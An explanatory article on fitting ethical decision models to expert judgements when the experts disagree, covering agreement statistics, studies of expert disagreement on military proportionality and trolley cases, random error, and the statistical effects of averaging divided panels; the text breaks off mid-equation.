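# Fitting ethical decision models to expert judgement when the experts disagree

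## What it means to calibrate an ethical model against experts

An ethical decision model is a computer program that takes a description of a choice and returns an ethical assessment of it, such as that one of two military actions is less wrong than the other, or that doctors should go ahead with a treatment. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, describes two ways to build one. In the top-down approach, engineers write an ethical theory or a set of rules into the program, but philosophers disagree about which theory is right. In the bottom-up approach, engineers collect people's judgements and have the program infer a pattern from them. A compromise is to take the relevant considerations from ethics and infer the importance of each from people's judgements.

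Calibration means setting those importances so that the program's answers match the people's as closely as possible. For professional decisions, designers tend to use experts. In *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016) fitted their model to 86 experts. They had built an earlier model on the assumption that experts in the field and in ethics are the best available measure of the harm an action may do. But experts often disagree, and a program can match a divided group fairly well on average while matching hardly any of its members across all the decisions.

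### The procedure in five steps

Suppose a hospital wants a model to advise on confused patients who refuse a treatment. The designers first choose two ethically relevant features, each scored from 0 to 3: how much leaving the patient alone violates a duty to prevent harm, and how much treating violates respect for the patient's wishes. Each principle also gets a weight, which sets how much a violation of it counts. The model recommends treatment if the weighted violation from leaving the patient alone exceeds the weighted violation from treating. A feature the designers leave out, such as the family's views, can never affect the answer. Adding features does not always help, though. When Sivill fitted a model of this general type to answers on 20 varied dilemmas, its accuracy rose with the number of features up to seven and then fell.

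Next they write cases. The useful ones are those in which the principles conflict, because a case in which they all favour the same answer provides no information about their weights. Then they collect ratings. A rater is any person or model that assesses a case, and the panel is the group of human raters whose answers serve as the standard. Five doctors answer as follows.

| Case | Harm if untreated | Strength of objection | Treat | Do not treat |
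|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The fourth step is to calibrate the weights. With equal weights, the model recommends treatment only in case A and agrees with 15 of the 20 ratings. If harm counts 1.75 times as much as objection, the model's answer on B changes to "treat" and agreement rises to 16 of 20, or 80%. At 2.5 times, its answer on C changes as well and agreement drops back to 15. The designers therefore keep 1.75, although any value between 1.5 and 2 fits the ratings equally well. No set of answers could exceed 80% agreement with these five doctors, because two of them dissent on B and two on C. The calibrated model gives the modal answer, the one most of the panel chose, in every case.

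Many real models produce a probability instead of a flat yes or no. In a choice between patients A and B, the Bradley–Terry model sets

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β × (A's value − B's value),

where the sum runs over the features and β is the weight of each. If the two weighted totals are equal, the predicted chance of choosing A is 50%. A lead of 1 for A makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Calibration then means finding the weights that make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible.

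The last step is to test the model on held-out cases, which were not used in the fitting. Suppose the hospital has two. In case E (harm 3, objection 2), the model recommends treatment and four of the five doctors agree. In case F (harm 1, objection 1), it recommends treatment again, but three doctors would respect the refusal because so little is at stake. The model therefore matches 6 of the 10 individual judgements. No choice of weights can match the majority on both F and B, because F requires harm to count no more than objection and B requires it to count over 1.5 times as much. The doctors are using some consideration that the model lacks and that could not be detected from the four original cases.

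Sivill ran this sort of test on data from a virtual-reality driving study in which 201 people made a series of forced choices about whom to hit. The model predicted 82% of the answers not used to fit it, and did better than a version with equal weights. Adding the participants' replies to general ethical questions raised the best accuracy to 85.5%. Sivill cautions that such results hold only relative to the assumptions that go into the model.

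### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons in which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, since two people who say "treat" to almost everything will agree most of the time without looking at the cases. Chance-corrected measures subtract that. The best known, Cohen's kappa, compares two raters:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Po is the observed agreement rate. Pe is the agreement rate expected if each rater kept their usual proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. The statistic is 1 when agreement is full and 0 when it is at chance level.

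Meteorologists use the same formula to score forecasts against the weather. *Forecast verification*, an online guide, gives a made-up example in which 304 of a year's 365 daily rain forecasts, or 83%, were right. Random forecasts with the same proportion of rainy days would have been right on about 209 days. Kappa is therefore (304 − 209) / (365 − 209), or 0.61.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) set out the calculation in *Measuring agreement among several raters*. Po is the share of rater pairs who agree on each case, averaged over the cases. Pe comes from squaring each answer's share of all the ratings and adding up the squares. The example below has three raters and four new cases.

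| Case | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Pairs who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | treat | treat | treat | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | treat | treat | treat | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | treat | treat | treat | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | treat | treat | do not treat | 1 of 3 |

Ten of the twelve pairs agree, so Po is 83%, the same as for the rain forecasts. But 11 of the 12 answers are "treat", so Pe is (11/12)² + (1/12)², or 85%. Kappa is therefore (0.833 − 0.847) / (1 − 0.847), about −0.09. By this measure, the raters agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. If they had instead all said "treat" to two cases and "do not treat" to a third, and had split two to one against treatment on the fourth, the agreement rate would still be 83%, but kappa would be 0.66.

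Statisticians call this a paradox, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through two-rater examples, one of which also has high agreement and a negative kappa. Some alternative measures stay close to the raw agreement rate in such a table. But kappa's low value is informative, because twelve answers with a single "no" give almost no evidence that the raters can tell a case for treatment from a case against it. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, therefore warn against fixed cut-offs, such as the widely used rule that anything above 0.6 is "substantial", and against comparing values across studies with different mixes of answers.

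Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. In the table above both are one in six, so alpha is exactly 0. Fleiss' kappa differs slightly because its formula treats the number of ratings as infinite when calculating chance agreement, while alpha uses the actual number. Zapf and colleagues found practically no difference between the two in 81 simulated settings with complete data. Alpha is better when raters skip cases. With half the ratings missing, it stayed accurate, while Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20%. Alpha can also account for distance on an ordered scale, so that "clearly wrong" against "somewhat wrong" counts as a smaller disagreement than "clearly wrong" against "clearly right".

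Goodman and Kruskal's gamma also suits ordered answers. The textbook version compares how two raters order each pair of cases. A pair is concordant if both raters put the same case higher, discordant if they put the cases in opposite orders, and excluded if either rater ties them. Gamma is (C − D) / (C + D), where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. Reed and colleagues use the same formula, but their C is the number of times two raters gave the same answer to a scenario, and their D is the number of times they gave different answers. Their version equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so zero means the raters agreed on half the answers. It does not correct for chance agreement. For the table above, it is 0.67.

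### Why raters differ

None of these statistics shows where a disagreement comes from. Some disagreement is random error, which would not recur if a rater saw the same case again, and some is stable difference, which persists because raters weigh things differently. Telling them apart requires having each rater judge the same case more than once, which most surveys of moral judgement do not do.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people recruited online choose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some choices recurred in every session. In one of these, 63% of all answers favoured the same patient, yet each participant gave his or her own more frequent answer about 86% of the time. That figure would have been roughly 65% if everyone had shared the same 63% leaning and answered at random around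 it. Most of the split therefore came from stable differences between participants, and the rest from random error. Participants changed their answers most often when the two patients scored nearly equally under their own weights.

The fitting also adds some noise. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a rater who always follows the same rule and fitted a separate model to each session's answers. These models agreed with one another on only about 89% of all possible comparisons.

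Raters can also change their minds for good reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people through at least three sessions of kidney choices and found that they changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, more often in cases with more trade-offs. Some came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, and others wavered without clear direction. Because a considered change of view is not random error, designers have to decide whether to fit the earlier answer or the later one. Both studies used lay participants, so their percentages may not hold for experts.

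Experts may also disagree about the case itself. Two doctors may weigh harm against refusal identically but disagree about case B because only one expects the treatment to work, or because they interpret "objects strongly" differently. Reed and colleagues suspect something similar of military experts, who may let their estimates of an action's effectiveness influence an answer that is supposed to be purely ethical. This kind of disagreement persists when the survey is repeated, so it will look like a stable difference between experts, and calibration will wrongly absorb it into the principle weights. The remedy is to add the missing fact to the case and ask again.

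### What a percentage can mean

Statisticians also use "calibration" to mean that the probabilities a model states match the frequencies observed, a property best called probability calibration. A forecaster is calibrated in this sense if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) applies the idea to votes. Among questions on which 60% of raters chose the leading option, that option must be correct 60% of the time. Unlike calibration against a panel, which requires only the panel, this can be checked only on questions with known answers.

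*Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains why the share of experts who vote for an answer need not equal the probability that the answer is right. If raters make independent random errors and each is right 60% of the time, the majority view among five raters is right 68% of the time and among 101 raters about 98%, although the vote share stays near 60% in both cases. Stable differences between raters do not average out like this. The split on case B may well remain three to two even if a thousand more doctors are asked.

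Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, accept that some disagreements are permanent. They argue that a model's probabilities should not be judged against the majority answer in such cases, and compare them with the spread of human answers instead. *Express Your Doubts* objects that this makes the share of raters the right probability by definition. An ethical model's probability could mean two very different things. "70% treat" may mean that seven in ten experts would say "treat", which anyone can check by asking more experts, or that treatment has a 70% chance of being the right thing to do, which no survey can check.

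### Three claims for a fitted model

The most modest claim a designer can make is that the model predicts what experts say. Agreement on held-out cases is direct evidence for this claim. Reed and colleagues claim no more than this, describing their model as limited to simulating human raters' decisions.

The claim that the model advises as an expert would is stronger than the claim that it matches a panel's yes-or-no answers. An expert adviser also asks for missing facts, notices when a case is unusual, and can give reasons. Matching the panel's answers doesn't show that the model can do any of this. Reed and colleagues nevertheless intend their model to support commanders' decisions, a use that relies on the stronger claim.

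The boldest claim is that the model gives the right answer. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that no match with survey answers can show this. Survey answers describe what people say they would do, which doesn't by itself establish what anyone ought to do. Testing whether the model is right requires a correct answer to compare it with, and philosophers disagree about whether ethics has correct answers and, if it does, whether expert judgements reveal them.

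A weather model avoids this difficulty because its forecasts can be checked against the actual weather. If forecasters disagree on Monday about whether it will rain on Tuesday, a rain gauge will show whether it did. Gauges have errors too, as *Forecast verification* points out, but these are usually small compared with the forecast's errors, and they do not depend on what the forecasters believed. The hospital can likewise find out whether a patient recovered after treatment. But it cannot measure whether treating that patient over an objection was right, so it can only compare the model's answer with the judgements of more raters.

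## Experiments and surveys on how far experts agree, and how they differ from lay people

If a designer can only check a model against more raters, the choice of raters matters a great deal. Experts might make a better panel than lay people because they agree more with one another, respond to the relevant facts, or ignore irrelevant ones. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested all three possibilities on one question from the law of war, which is how many civilian deaths a military attack may cause.

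### How many civilian deaths an attack may cause

The proportionality principle in international humanitarian law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is disproportionate to the attack's military value, but it sets no numerical threshold. To find out what thresholds people would set, researchers surveyed 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read about two operations, one against the enemy's main headquarters and one against a relatively small airbase.

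The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019) describes the procedure. Respondents first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said it was could then permit the attack only if it put no lives at risk, permit it whatever the number of casualties, permit it up to a number of deaths they had to name, or say that they could not offer a reasoned answer. Since both targets had real military value, the researchers expected anyone who understood the principle to name a number.

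The experts did better than lay people on understanding and on sensitivity to relevant facts. Academics and officers were less likely to choose "none" or "any number" than lay people, who divided fairly evenly between those two answers and a specific figure. Experts also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, while lay people gave nearly the same range of numbers for both.

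But the experts' numbers were far apart. For the headquarters, the academics' median was 125 deaths, and the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 450. So at least a quarter of the academics who named a number would accept 450 deaths or more, while half would accept no more than 125. Even the 40th and 60th percentiles were 100 deaths apart. The officers' median was 50 and the gap between their quartiles was 183, so their spread relative to the median was almost the same as the academics' (3.7 times the median, compared with 3.6). These figures understate the disagreement, because they leave out everyone who answered "none" or "any number".

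Lay people's numbers for the headquarters had a smaller spread than the experts' numbers. This does not show that they agreed more, because their median was also lower, and the researchers found that groups with higher medians consistently had wider spreads. They connect this pattern with "psychic numbing", a tendency to become less sensitive to each additional death as the total grows. For the airbase, all three groups gave similar distributions. Expertise made people respond to the value of the target but did not bring their numbers closer together.

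American academics and officers allowed more deaths than their non-American counterparts and agreed less among themselves. A model fitted to American officers' answers would therefore be more permissive than one fitted to Israeli officers' answers, though both would be based on expert judgement.

Finally, the researchers tested for bias by varying the order of the two targets, whether respondents saw an irrelevant number beforehand, and whether the attack was in the future or the past. Academics were no less susceptible to these influences than lay people. Officers showed no significant bias, but there were only 234 of them and their answers varied widely, so the study could have missed a modest one. *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) offers some support for a real difference between officers and the other groups. Broude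 and Levy tested whether knowing how an operation turned out changes people's view of the original decision, which it should not do under the law. It generally did, but somewhat less among experts, and people with operational experience may be less prone to it than lawyers.

In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says that applying the principle requires a coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths. The researchers had hoped that experts would help them find it, "but they couldn't". The coefficient is in effect a principle weight, and the experts agreed that it is positive but disagreed about its size. If a model only had to rank the two targets by how much harm they justify, most experts would probably agree on the answer. They would be divided if it had to determine whether an attack on the headquarters may kill 200 people,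 since between a quarter and a half of the academics who named a number would allow that many deaths. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, argues that disagreement this wide casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

Some of the spread may arise because the descriptions were short and respondents imagined different wars. Short written cases, or vignettes, are good for isolating causes. If two randomly chosen groups read the same material in different orders and answer differently, the order caused the difference. But vignettes cannot show whether officers with a full intelligence file, a legal adviser and time to argue would settle on similar numbers. Amichai Cohen, who directs a security programme at the institute, thinks the number is the wrong thing to focus on. He would apply the principle to the process leading up to an attack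 and the investigation after it.

### Facts and politics in judgements of targeted killing

An earlier experiment shows more clearly what experts bring to a case besides its facts. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, asked 331 Israeli legal experts to assess a military plan to kill suspected terrorists. About half were practising lawyers or other legal professionals, and the rest were law graduates studying for a master's degree. Each read one of 16 randomly assigned versions of the plan, which paired one of four goals with one of four levels of harm to human rights.

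Respondents were 20 percentage points more likely to judge a plan proportionate if it aimed to prevent an attack rather than punish a past one. Placing the target's car outside an urban area, which reduces the danger to bystanders, added 24 points. But telling respondents that the attack to be prevented was severe made almost no difference, although severity is central to the legal test. The authors acknowledge that they may have worded that version badly.

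Political position made a bigger difference than any single fact. Hawks judged the plan proportionate 91% of the time, centrists 78% and doves 52%. Yet the facts shifted hawks and doves by similar amounts, so a fitted model would give the two groups roughly the same principle weights but different thresholds for approval. Political position did not explain all the disagreement, since the doves were almost evenly split among themselves.

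This part of the study is only correlational. Nobody can randomly assign political positions to lawyers, so another difference between hawks and doves, such as their experience of the conflict, could be responsible. The researchers also suspect that in a real operation the facts would matter more and ideology less.

Israeli law requires a targeted killing to pass four tests: the goal must be worthy, the plan must be an effective way to achieve it, no less harmful way may be available, and the benefit must justify the harm. The lawyers answered a yes-or-no question on each. Requiring a "yes" to all four made approval much less likely than requiring it only on the last, but the judgements were no more responsive to the facts and no less dependent on politics. The comparison is limited because every lawyer answered all four questions, so nobody applied the last test alone. Still, it gives designers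 little reason to expect that splitting an ethical question into steps will make a panel agree more.

### Order and wording effects in professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that changing the order of hypothetical moral cases shifted philosophers' verdicts about as much as it shifted those of two comparison groups, even though philosophers have more practice than almost anyone at judging such cases.

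Those philosophers may not have been specialists in the cases, or may have answered too fast. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) addressed both possibilities in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked participants about their familiarity and expertise, and told a random half to reflect on each case, consider different ways of describing it, and wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

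The main cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by doing something that kills one other person. In Switch, the person diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one. In Push, the person shoves a hiker wearing a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Participants saw Switch and one of the other two in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two mean ratings divided by the standard deviation.

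| Case | Mean rating if seen first | Mean rating if seen second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

On average, people who saw Switch first rated diverting the boxcar as slightly good, while those who had just judged Push or Drop rated it as slightly bad. Order also changed how many people saw a moral difference between the cases. The share who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

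These figures combine philosophers and other academics, because the order effects in the two groups were about the same size. The study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a small difference in their ratings. Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but did not reduce the order effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected by order. Among 99 professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated their two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. This shift was larger than among other philosophers, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

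Wording had an even stronger effect. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves no one. In this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of people saved, and 79% chose it when the same options were worded in terms of deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

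These answers could be rational if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option more attractive when the text mentions survivors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people who read it this way should have shown the same pattern in the second scenario they saw, but participants' second answers moved towards their first. Experts on framing effects would also know that the numbers are meant to be exact. Poor reasoning in general does not explain the answers either, since earlier studies that Schwitzgebel and Cushman review found philosophers better than comparison groups at weighing arguments and at resisting tempting wrong answers to simple maths problems.

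Order effects can make a panel seem to agree more than it does. If every expert sees the cases in the same order, that order shifts all their answers in the same direction, and a model calibrated to those answers will include the shift as if it were shared ethical judgement. Randomising the order for each expert removes this shared shift from the average, but makes the experts appear to disagree more.

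Experts' general positions can be steadier than their judgements of particular cases. In the 2015 study, participants judged the cases and then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which in this version holds that using a person's death as a means to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Among philosophers, 59% accepted it if Switch had come first and 62% if it had come second, a difference well within chance, although their verdicts on the cases moved easily. General positions can also shift with the order of the cases. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine when Switch came first and only 46% when Push did.

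These answers were all hypothetical, but Ori Plonsky and colleagues analysed real decisions in 386,109 American asylum cases from 1980 to 2013, as the Israel Democracy Institute describes. Judges granted asylum in 33% of the first cases they heard in a day and nearly 60% of the sixth. Much of this rise probably reflects differences between judges, since some hear more cases a day than others. After adjustment for these differences, each later position raises the odds of asylum by 5.4%, which would take the rate from 33% to about 39% by the sixth case. The researchers believe the order of cases was close to random but cannot be certain. In three experiments where they randomised the order, lay people also became more lenient as they went along.

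### How much of the disagreement is random error

No expert in the experiments judged the same case twice, so estimates of random error have to come from studies of lay people.

The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues is the most useful, because its participants judged the same cases up to 20 times. In one case, they chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, and a patient who would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. They chose the first patient 53% of the time, so two answers from different participants would conflict about 50% of the time. Two answers from the same participant would conflict only about 19% of the time. By this reckoning, about two-fifths of the disagreement was random error and the rest was stable differences between participants.

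In general, let p be one participant's own probability of choosing the first patient, and P the average of p over all participants. Then

share due to random error = (average of 2p(1 − p)) / (2P(1 − P)).

The numerator is the chance that a participant contradicts himself or herself, and the denominator is the chance that two different participants contradict each other. The averages and standard deviations that Boerstler and colleagues published give these rough estimates for the three cases that divided people most:

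| Choices for the more popular patient | Conflict between two participants | Conflict within one participant | Share due to random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 50% | 19% | 39% |
| 63% | 47% | 20% | 44% |
| 72% | 40% | 17% | 42% |

Carelessness does not seem to explain much of this inconsistency. Participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Answers that went against a participant's usual choice also took longer than the others. Only 5 of the 52 participants always gave the same answer to each of the six repeated cases, three of which were easy.

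Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) found a similar figure with a different kind of study. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, 288 people rated six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then rated them again about a week later with the characters' names changed. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. If people's underlying views stayed the same over the week, 66% of the variation in ratings comes from stable differences between people and 34% from random error. The error share ranges from 26% to 45% across the six dilemmas. On average, 14% of participants switched sides on a given dilemma, and just over half switched on at least one.

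Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of these people back for a third round to test whether some had changed their minds for good reasons. A considered change of view ought to last, but people who had switched sides once were more likely than others to switch again, returning to their original side. Those who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds accounted for only 19% of the switches. There may also be some real drift in people's views. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session of their own kidney study and found that two models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, whereas purely random error would not depend on the gap.

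Boerstler and colleagues also compared models fitted to participants' answers, and in this comparison people look far less consistent. Models fitted to different sessions of the same participant agreed on 80% of all possible choices, and models of different participants agreed on 73%. But the single-session models were each fitted to about 60 answers, and the models of different participants to several hundred each. The simulated rater with a fixed rule showed that models fitted to a single session can disagree just because they have so little data, a problem that the repeated cases avoid.

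Estimates of random error based on repeated questions can be too low, because people who remember their earlier answers will repeat them, or too high, because reasoned changes of mind are counted as random error.

It is unknown whether experts are steadier than these lay participants, but even if they are not, random error is unlikely to explain the spread in the proportionality experiment. The academics' median for the headquarters was 125 deaths, so their 25th percentile was at most 125. Their 75th percentile was 450 deaths higher than their 25th, which makes it at least 4.6 times as large. If two-fifths of the variation was random error, and an expert was as likely to double a number as to halve it, then removing the error would reduce a ratio of 4.6 to about 3.3, assuming a roughly bell-shaped spread on a logarithmic scale. An academic at the upper quartile would still accept more than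 three times as many civilian deaths as one at the lower quartile.

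## What disagreement does to a fitted model, in statistical theory

The proportionality experts would still disagree widely without random error, so anyone who calibrates a single model to such a panel is fitting it to people who weigh things differently. Invented numbers are enough to show much of what follows from this, because it is arithmetic.

### The agreement ceiling

Suppose a large panel of experts must choose one of three actions, and 47% choose the first, 35% the second and 18% the third. The chance that two randomly chosen experts agree is 0.47² + 0.35² + 0.18², or about 38%. A model that gives the most common answer agrees with a randomly chosen expert 47% of the time. No other answer would agree more often, so 47% is the agreement ceiling for this case. For a set of cases, the ceiling is the average of each case's largest share.

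The modal answer never does worse than the experts do with one another. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and M is the largest of them, then

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² ≤ Mp₁ + Mp₂ + Mp₃ = M,

because no share is larger than M and the shares add up to 1. The same proof works for any number of answers. The two sides are equal only when the panel is unanimous or splits evenly among the answers it gives. With two possible answers, the gap is widest at a split of 75% to 25%, where experts agree with one another 62.5% of the time and the model agrees with them 75% of the time.

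The hospital example has the same gap. The calibrated model matched 80% of the five doctors' ratings, while the doctors matched one another only 70% of the time. All 10 pairs of doctors agreed on cases A and D, but only 4 pairs agreed on each of cases B and C.

A model can therefore agree with experts more than they agree with each other without making better ethical judgements than they do. Simply choosing the most common answer in each case would reach the ceiling, and that requires no knowledge of ethics. Whether the most common answer deserves more trust than a single expert's depends on why the experts disagree. A majority vote reduces random error, but if the experts differ in stable ways, it only reproduces the view of the largest group. The agreement rate is 47% in both situations, so it can't distinguish between them.

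The agreement rate also penalises realistic imitation. A program that gave the three answers at random in the panel's proportions would behave like a randomly chosen expert and score 38%.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few ratings

The true ceiling depends on what all the relevant experts would say, and a small panel makes it look too high. If those experts are evenly divided, the ceiling is 50%. But a random panel of five always has a majority of at least three, which on average holds 69% of the votes.

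In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) devised a correction for this. Their dataset has two parts. One contains 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with 626,714 verdicts from other users. The other contains 10,000 pairs of actions. At least five crowd workers judged each pair, choosing the less ethical action.

They imagine an oracle that knows what share of the population would give each answer, but not how the people in the sample voted. They use the votes on all the cases to estimate how lopsided the shares usually are, combine this with the votes on each case, and calculate the oracle's expected score. In simulations that resembled the anecdotes, their estimate of the oracle's accuracy was off by 0.1%. With only three raters per case, it was off by 1.1%.

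The scores below are macro-averaged F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare answers as much influence as common ones.

| | Human raters | Best model tested | Estimated best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes | 0.490 | 0.305 | 0.707 |
| Pairs of actions | 0.804 | 0.783 | 0.846 |

A model that scored 0.6 on the anecdotes would beat the human raters but still be well below the best possible score. The oracle scores below 1 because F1 is calculated against the majority verdict in each sample, which can differ from the majority in the population when the sample is small. The median anecdote had only eight verdicts. The estimate is an upper limit on how well any model could predict this community's verdicts, and doesn't measure whether those verdicts are right.

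### Why the average of a divided panel is stable

When experts give ratings on a scale, designers often fit the model to the average rating. Such averages can be highly reproducible even if the experts disagree deeply.

The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that comes from differences between the cases, and would therefore recur with other raters. Suppose a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.24. If their total variance is 1, then 0.24 comes from the cases and 0.76 from the individual expert. Averaging over k experts leaves the first part alone and divides the second by k, so the reliability of the average is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.76/k). For any single-rater reliability r, this becomes the Spearman–Brown formula:

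R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With 25 experts, R is 6 / 6.76, or about 0.89. If the designer recruited another 25 experts from the same population, the two groups' average ratings would correlate at about 0.89, although the ratings of any two individuals correlate at only 0.24.

| Experts averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation of the average with one further expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
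| 5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.48 |

The last column cannot exceed √0.24, or about 0.49, because even a perfect model of the average rating would account for only 24% of the variation in a typical expert's ratings.

High reliability means that the designer has measured the average precisely. Reliability can be high even when the experts don't share the average view, because the formula treats stable differences between experts just like random error. High reliability also does not guarantee that the average applies to a different population, such as Israeli officers instead of American ones.

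### Two camps and one set of weights

Suppose the hospital's doctors now rate how strongly they favour treatment, with negative numbers for opposing it. Half of them put preventing harm first and rate each case as 3 × harm − 1 × objection. The other half put the patient's wishes first and use 1 × harm − 3 × objection. If everyone rates the same cases, an ordinary least-squares fit, which minimises the squared errors, gives exactly the average of the doctors' weights. The fitted model is therefore 2 × harm − 2 × objection, which no doctor uses.

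| Harm | Objection | Harm-first doctors | Wishes-first doctors | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −7 | −2 |

In the third case every doctor has a firm opinion, yet the model treats the choice as evenly balanced. The problem is worse when the camps disagree about which way a consideration counts. Suppose half the doctors count a family's demand for treatment as a reason to treat, and the other half count it as a reason not to, because they suspect the family is pressuring the patient. Weights of +2 and −2 average to zero, so a consideration that matters to every doctor has no effect on the model's output.

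Adding more raters does not solve this problem. With a thousand doctors in each camp, the designer could estimate the weights very precisely, but they would still be 2 and 2. If 60% of the doctors put harm first, the weights become 2.2 and 1.8, so the model's ethics depend partly on which doctors took part.

A designer who collects yes-or-no answers and maximises the agreement rate gets a different result. If 60% of doctors are in the harm-first camp, the best-scoring model gives that camp's answer in every disputed case, and the other 40% have no influence on it. If the camps are evenly split, both camps' answers score equally well, and the data cannot determine the weights. The choice of fitting method is therefore an ethical one, though it can easily be mistaken for a technical one, because it determines whether a minority's views are blended in or outvoted.

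Fitting a separate model to each doctor would reveal the two camps if each doctor had judged enough cases. A common compromise is a hierarchical model, which estimates individual weights but assumes that they follow a bell curve around a group norm. Sivill questions whether most people's weights really lie close to the norm, as a model by Kim and colleagues assumes. In the hospital, a bell curve centred on weights of 2 and 2 would place most doctors near that centre, where there are none. The model would also pull its estimate for a doctor who had judged only a few cases towards the centre.

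Sometimes disagreement about weights does no harm. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a dispute over which bullet the Denver police should use. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what mattered to them, and they named stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored the bullets on each criterion. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The bullet that scored highest was better than the existing one on all three criteria, so it would have outscored the existing one under any weights, and all sides accepted it.

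Dawes also points out that models with different weights often give similar answers. If X and Y are two unrelated considerations in favour of an option, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. The totals agree less if options that score high on X tend to score low on Y. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the correlation between the totals falls to 0.50, and if X and Y correlate at −0.8, it falls to zero. Designers of ethical models deliberately choose cases in which principles conflict, and these are the cases where different weights lead to different answers.

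### When a model of a judge beats the judge

A fitted model has one well-documented advantage over a human expert, which is that it has no off days. Judgement bootstrapping exploits this by fitting a linear model to one expert's judgements and then using the model in the expert's place. (It has nothing to do with the resampling method that statisticians also call bootstrapping.)

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Each psychologist had rated 861 patients using the patients' 11 scores on a personality test. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings without using the actual diagnoses, and compared both the ratings and the model's predictions with those diagnoses. The model was more accurate than the psychologist it was fitted to for 86% of the psychologists.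 The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted each model to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time.

An equation from the psychology of judgement explains the result:

judge's accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

model's accuracy = G·Re.

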